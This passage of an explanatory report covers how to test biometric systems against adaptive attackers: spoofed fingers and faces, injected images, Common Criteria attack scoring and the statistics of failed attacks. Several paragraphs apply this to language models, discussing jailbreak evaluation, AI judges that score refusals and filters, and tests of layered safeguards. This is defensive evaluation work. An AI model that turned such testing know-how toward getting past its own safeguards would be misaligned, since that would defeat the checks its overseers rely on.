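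The FIDO Alliance and NIST each set separate limits for ordinary impostors and for fakes. The table compares these limits with those in Google's compatibility rules for Android, which sort biometric unlocking into three classes.

| Rules | FAR or false match rate | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance, highest level | below 0.01% | up to 7% of each tested type |
| NIST | 0.01% or less | below 7% |
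| Android class 3 | below 0.002% | up to 7% |
| Android class 2 | below 0.002% | up to 20% |
| Android class 1 | below 0.002% | up to 30% |

All three Android classes have the same FAR limit, so a buyer can't tell a phone's class from its FAR. The classes differ in how often they may accept fakes, and Android lets apps protect cryptographic keys only with class 3. A phone that barely met both class 3 limits would accept fakes 3,500 times as often as strangers.

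A laboratory can check all these limits with a fixed set of fakes.

### Tests for European trust services

The European standards body ETSI (2025) sets rules for checking people's identities remotely, for example before a company issues them a certificate for electronic signatures. A provider that compares faces automatically must state targets for FAR, FRR, APCER and BPCER that are at least as good as industry best practice. ETSI gives no number for APCER because it expects the technology to improve quickly. Providers must meet their targets for FAR and APCER, but ETSI only recommends that they meet those for FRR and BPCER.

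None of these four rates measures the share of fakes that the whole system accepts. ETSI notes that providers can apply the measures in ISO/IEC 30107-3 to either the image-capture part or the full system, depending on the system's design. A provider could therefore report good results for the detector and the matcher separately without showing how many fakes get past both.

Providers must regularly test their fake detection against updated reference datasets, which contain fixed attacks. An accredited laboratory must also evaluate it before the end of 2026 and at least every two years after that. This evaluation follows ISO/IEC 19989-3, which applies the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing security products. Evaluators look for weaknesses in the particular product, assuming an attacker with a stated level of skill and resources. Of the requirements described here, this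 evaluation is the closest to an adaptive attack, though how close depends on the time and access the laboratory gets.

Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, still reported the deadline in October. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) will make the rules the reference standard under EU law for companies that issue qualified certificates, the kind with the strongest legal status, but only from 19 August 2027. A provider that misses the 2026 deadline will therefore fail to meet ETSI's specification months before the regulation applies.

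The regulation also requires fully automated services to base their FAR and FRR targets on an analysis of risks and threats. If a provider also offers a service in which a person takes part, the automated service's targets must be at least as strict as that service's.

### Tests for injected images

A detector can do very well in tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3 yet have no defence against injected images, which bypass the camera. According to slides on NIST's website, the standard does not cover injection, and an injected deepfake loses little or no image quality and shows no sign of a screen for a detector to find.

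CEN, another European standards body, published a separate specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), for provisional use, with an initial life of three years. ETSI requires an accredited laboratory to test providers against it before the end of 2026 and at least every two years after that. Providers must pass at the Substantial level to offer basic identity checking and at the High level to offer the higher level of checking.

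Physical identity documents need similar protection when people show them to a camera remotely. The European Commission requires a laboratory or national authority to test the safeguards against false documents and injected video by 19 August 2027, and every two years after that. ETSI recommends detecting morphed photographs but does not require it.

The US Department of Homeland Security runs its own tests of remote identity checks. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reported in September that the department was extending the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated IDs. Unless the testers also adjust the fakes to each product, the tests will use fixed attacks.

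## Designing a test against an adaptive attacker

A laboratory can present the same fakes to every product, but an adaptive attacker studies one product and looks for whatever that product gets wrong. To measure this risk, testers have to do the same within agreed limits. They can work in this order:

1. Write the threat model.
2. List the points where an attacker could enter.
3. Fix each design's threshold.
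4. Tailor an attack to each design.
5. Plot success against effort.
6. Report the accounts that are easiest to break into.
7. Hold back some types of attack from the designers.
8. Test again after changes.

### Threat model, entry points and thresholds

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives advice for testing image classifiers, but most of it applies to other systems too. It recommends a threat model precise enough for an experiment to contradict it. "Our face lock is secure" is too vague. A better claim would be that somebody with public photographs of the owner, $500 and a week to prepare can open fewer than 5% of phones within five tries. If a tester opens half the phones with a $4,000 mask, the result is worth knowing, but it doesn't refute the claim.

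Testers should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a small secret if the operator can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a matcher's threshold usually fails the second because an attacker can submit samples and see which ones the matcher accepts.

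For language models, the UK government's AI Security Institute gives similar advice. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind.

*Description of Metrics for the Evaluation of Vulnerabilities to Indirect Attacks* (Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues, 2013) lists ten points where somebody could attack a biometric system. Attackers can present a fake to the sensor, change the templates in the database, or replace the feature extractor, the matcher or the program that makes the decision. The other five points are the links that carry data between these parts. Zhao and colleagues' random vectors, for example, enter between the feature extractor and the matcher. A tester may leave a point out, perhaps because the operator keeps the matcher on a guarded server, but the report should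 give the reason.

Before any attack, Galbally and colleagues measure the false accept rate (FAR) and the false reject rate (FRR) at the threshold the system will use. Two designs being compared should have the same FRR.

### An attack for each design

ISO/IEC (2024) describes a two-stage search in its standard for testing presentation attack detection. The tester first tries a range of fakes, then takes each one that got through and presents it many more times. Under the strictest version, a fake counts as successful if it gets through even once more. If a fake falls short, the tester should try to improve how they make or present it.

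Attacks on software need the same kind of refinement. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to ask why existing attacks might fail against a defence, then change the attacks accordingly. A well-known attack with its default settings is a poor test because its inventors tuned it against older defences. When a program can generate the attacks, as Ballard and colleagues' program did with handwriting forgeries, testers can try many variations with little effort.

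In this invented example, designs A and B both reject 3% of genuine users. The testers have a ready-made attack, a printed photograph, and they spend 100 hours developing a new attack on each design. They then try all three attacks on both designs.

| Attack | Accepted by A | Accepted by B |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 5% | 20% |
| Attack tailored to A | 70% | 10% |
| Attack tailored to B | 15% | 35% |

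An attacker who studies A succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 35% for one who studies B, so B is safer against a determined attacker. A tester who used only the photograph would instead call A four times as safe as B.

The table also shows how a biased test could mislead even if all its numbers were correct. If A's manufacturer ran the test and spent all 100 hours attacking B, it would have only the first and last rows, and A would do better in both. The comparison is fair only if the testers work equally hard to break each design.

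### Rating the effort

The hours an attack takes are only one measure of its difficulty. Common Criteria (2022), the current evaluation method of the international scheme of the same name, adds up points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layperson, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
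| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited or unnecessary, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several custom-made types |

"Easy" access means the attacker needs the product for less than a day and uses fewer than ten copies. "Difficult" access means at least a month or at least 100 copies. If the attacker can't get enough access, the attack doesn't count as exploitable.

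Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011) gives an attack one score for working it out and another for carrying it out on a victim, then adds the two. A hypothetical attack on a phone's fingerprint reader might score as follows.

| Factor | Working it out | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks: 7 | One day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
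| Knowledge | Restricted documents: 3 | Public instructions: 0 |
| Access | Attacker's own phone: 0 | Victim's phone for an hour: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 20 | 4 |

The attack scores 24. For fingerprint products, a score of 20 to 27 means the product resists attackers with "Basic" potential, the lowest of four levels. Resisting attackers at the highest level requires a score above 42.

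If somebody publishes the method, later attackers can skip most of the first column, and the score could fall as low as 4. A score below 20 fails every level, so the phone would lose its rating even though nobody had changed it.

Common Criteria describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them. Adding the points treats specialised equipment as equivalent to about a month's work, which may be wrong for a particular attack. One factor can also replace another, since better equipment may save time and free software may make expertise unnecessary. Testers should therefore publish all five ratings along with the total.

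### Success against effort

Suppose the testers of designs A and B also recorded their best result as the work went on.

| Hours spent on the attack | Accepted by A | Accepted by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (printed photograph) | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |
| 40 | 30% | 33% |
| 100 | 70% | 35% |

Design A is safer against attackers who spend up to 40 hours, and B is safer against those who spend 100. A shop protecting loyalty points might choose A, while a bank might choose B. But A loses its advantage once somebody shares the 100-hour attack.

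The number of tries is another useful measure of effort. In an example from Common Criteria's fingerprint guidance, an attacker targets ten accounts. Five open on the second try, four on the third, and one never opens. The guidance summarises this as a success rate of 90%, with an average of 2.44 tries for each account that opened. A curve would show 0% after one try, 50% after two and 90% after three. From the curve, the operator could see that a limit of two tries would protect the four accounts that opened on the third, which the two summary figures don't show.

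A curve can also expose a faulty test. Carlini and colleagues list several results that a sound attack on an image classifier should produce.

| Expected result | What it may mean if this doesn't happen |
|---|---|
| Allowing larger changes raises the success rate | The search has a flaw |
| With no limit on changes, the attack always succeeds | The testers are applying the attack incorrectly |
| Doubling the length of the search makes little difference | The search stopped too early |
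| An attacker with full knowledge does better than one with less | The defence is obstructing the search, as thermometer encoding did |
| Random guessing finds nothing that the search missed | The search needs improvement |
| The attack works when the testers remove the defence | The attack itself doesn't work |

They warn against judging a defence by whether it satisfies every item on such a list. A useless defence could do so, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

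### Weak accounts and unseen attacks

An attacker can use different attacks on different accounts. Suppose the attack tailored to B opens 35 of 100 accounts and the photograph opens 20, including 12 that the tailored attack can't open. An attacker who can try both will open 47, so reporting only the best single attack's 35% would understate the risk. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend combining results input by input, which for a biometric system means counting an account as broken if any of the attacks opens it.

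The same records show which accounts are weakest. A tester might report the attackers' success rate for the most exposed tenth of users alongside the average. Some users will fall in that tenth by chance, so the tester should select the group from one round of attempts and measure its risk in another.

Training a defence on one attack can leave it open to others, as happened with most of Tong and colleagues' malware detectors. The testers should therefore withhold from the designers at least one type of attack that differs substantially from those used in training. ISO/IEC similarly calls for Common Criteria tests of biometric error rates to use subjects whom the developer doesn't know beforehand. Once the designers have seen a withheld attack and responded to it, the testers need a new one.

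### When to test again

Galbally and colleagues hold that a test result applies to one system at one threshold, and that a change to either calls for a new test. This includes changes that seem unrelated to security, such as lowering the threshold after customers with dry fingers complain.

New attacks can also make a result out of date. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if the last search was 30 days or more before the final report. The AI Security Institute advises developers to plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.

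### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent tries with one attack and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds less than about 1% of the time. For other large numbers of tries *n*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 tries with no successes.

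Independent tries are hard to get. If a tester makes 30 fake fingers and presents each ten times, a bad fake may fail all ten times for the same reason. In the extreme case, where each fake gives the same result every time, the test has only 30 independent tries and the bound rises to 9.5%.

The bound also applies only to the attack the tester tried, at the same quality and against similar accounts. A different attack could succeed every time. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who improves the fake after each failure, because that attacker's success rate changes between attempts. Nasr and colleagues write that an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

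One successful attack can be enough to show that a system is insecure. ISO/IEC explains that a product may pass a test with a standard set of fakes and still fail a Common Criteria evaluation because the evaluator builds one "golden fake" that works repeatedly. The fake must be within reach of the attackers that the evaluation assumes. This criterion is stricter than the FIDO Alliance's 7% limit for fakes.

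### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no attack in a stated set can succeed. In the earlier spam example, Filter B blocks any email with at least four of ten listed words, so it still blocks an email that contained eight of them after a spammer disguises any four. This proof covers every choice of four words, including those nobody has tried.

The proof applies only to emails with at least eight of the words, and it does not cover a spammer who disguises five of them or puts the message in a picture. Proofs for image classifiers have the same two limits. They show that no change below a certain size will fool the classifier on particular pictures, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these proofs guarantee nothing about other pictures.

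A certified bound can show which of two classifiers is safer when attacks alone cannot. Suppose a proof shows that small changes can fool classifier A on at most 40% of the test pictures, and an attack using changes of the same size fools classifier B on 50% of them. Classifier A is then safer on those pictures against changes of that size, regardless of the testers' skill.

Proofs of robustness were hard to obtain when Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019. Designers usually had to build a network specially to make a proof possible, and the best methods could certify robustness only to small changes in ImageNet photographs. Uncertified defences often seemed far more robust, but later attacks have shown that many of those estimates were too high.

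Many attacks also have no clear limits that a proof could use. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about language models. Changing a few pixels leaves a cat looking like a cat, so a proof can sensibly cover all small changes to a picture. But a jailbreak can be any text, because the model should never give the forbidden answer, whatever the wording. Fake fingers pose a similar difficulty, since nobody has a mathematical description of everything a person could mould from latex.

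### Cost, repeatability and skill

Adaptive tests take time, much of it spent on preparation. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 conference defences as attacking them. Designers can reduce this work for others by publishing their code and trained models. In biometrics, a model of the scores that fakes receive, like the one by Biggio and colleagues, can help testers decide which fakes are worth making.

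Testers can also set a limited budget and disclose it. iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) summarises a European standard, EN 17640, which defines testers' skill levels and estimates the work for each task so that laboratories can plan tests of a fixed length. Such a test measures attackers' success at one level of effort. If the budget runs out, the report should identify what the testers left undone, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* does for combined language model filters.

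Every figure in that 2026 study comes from tests against an attacker who knew the defence, and the researchers name the one defence they lacked the resources to test this way.

Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their language models without announcing it, so a team repeating a test may unknowingly attack a different system. Teams may also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Many use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and some of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. A filter that resembles the judge may get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful replies. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

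A successful attack is easier to confirm than a failed one. If the team that found the attack records the exact input and the system's version and settings, a second team can try the same input. Nobody can repeat a person's unsuccessful search as exactly.

A low attack success rate may only mean that the testers weren't very good. Giving them a system with a known weakness is one way to check, just as Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a new attack on deliberately broken models. Several teams working separately will also miss fewer weaknesses than a single team. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time attacking their own defences, since they know them best. But designers have a reason to stop early, so outside testers are still necessary.

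### Attackers stronger than the real ones

Some tests give the attacker advantages that few criminals have. Common Criteria's fingerprint guidance, for example, assumes the attacker already has the victim's fingerprint and has found the best material for copying it. If a phone fails under those conditions, a pickpocket may still be unable to unlock it.

The strength of the attacker in a test should suit the decision the test will inform. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security does not expect evaluators to test attacks that need more than the stated level of ability and resources. Designers can still learn from a stronger attack, because it may reveal a weakness that somebody will later exploit with less skill or fewer resources. Buyers should look at the results against attackers as strong as those they expect, allowing for the chance that somebody will publish the attack method.

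Preparing for an unrealistic attacker can also weaken security. The fusion rule that assumed perfect fakes accepted more actual fakes than the ordinary rule did. Carlini and colleagues add that when attacks are rare and do little damage, a defense may not be worth any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### When to test with random impostors

A zero-effort test is appropriate when the concern is accidental misidentification. A photo album that groups pictures by person might confuse two strangers, and an office time clock might credit one employee's hours to another, without anyone trying to deceive the system. The test subjects should resemble the actual users, and should include relatives if families will share the device.

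The same test suits a stranger who picks up a lost phone and tries their own finger. With a FAR of 0.002% and five tries, the stranger's chance of getting in is at most 0.01%, which is the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN on the first try. The figure no longer applies if the stranger lifts the owner's fingerprint from the screen and makes a copy.

Random tests rarely find very unusual failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. This may not matter for accidental errors, since ordinary users will hardly ever meet such an input, but an attacker can search for one.

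Supervision can rule out some attacks without any change to the classifier. ISO/IEC notes that a border gate under an officer's constant watch doesn't necessarily need to detect fakes, while a cash machine that relies on biometrics alone is more likely to need to. But a traveller who borrows a lookalike's passport uses no mask or photograph that the officer could notice. For that gate, the testers should pair each impostor with the most similar passport holder they can find.
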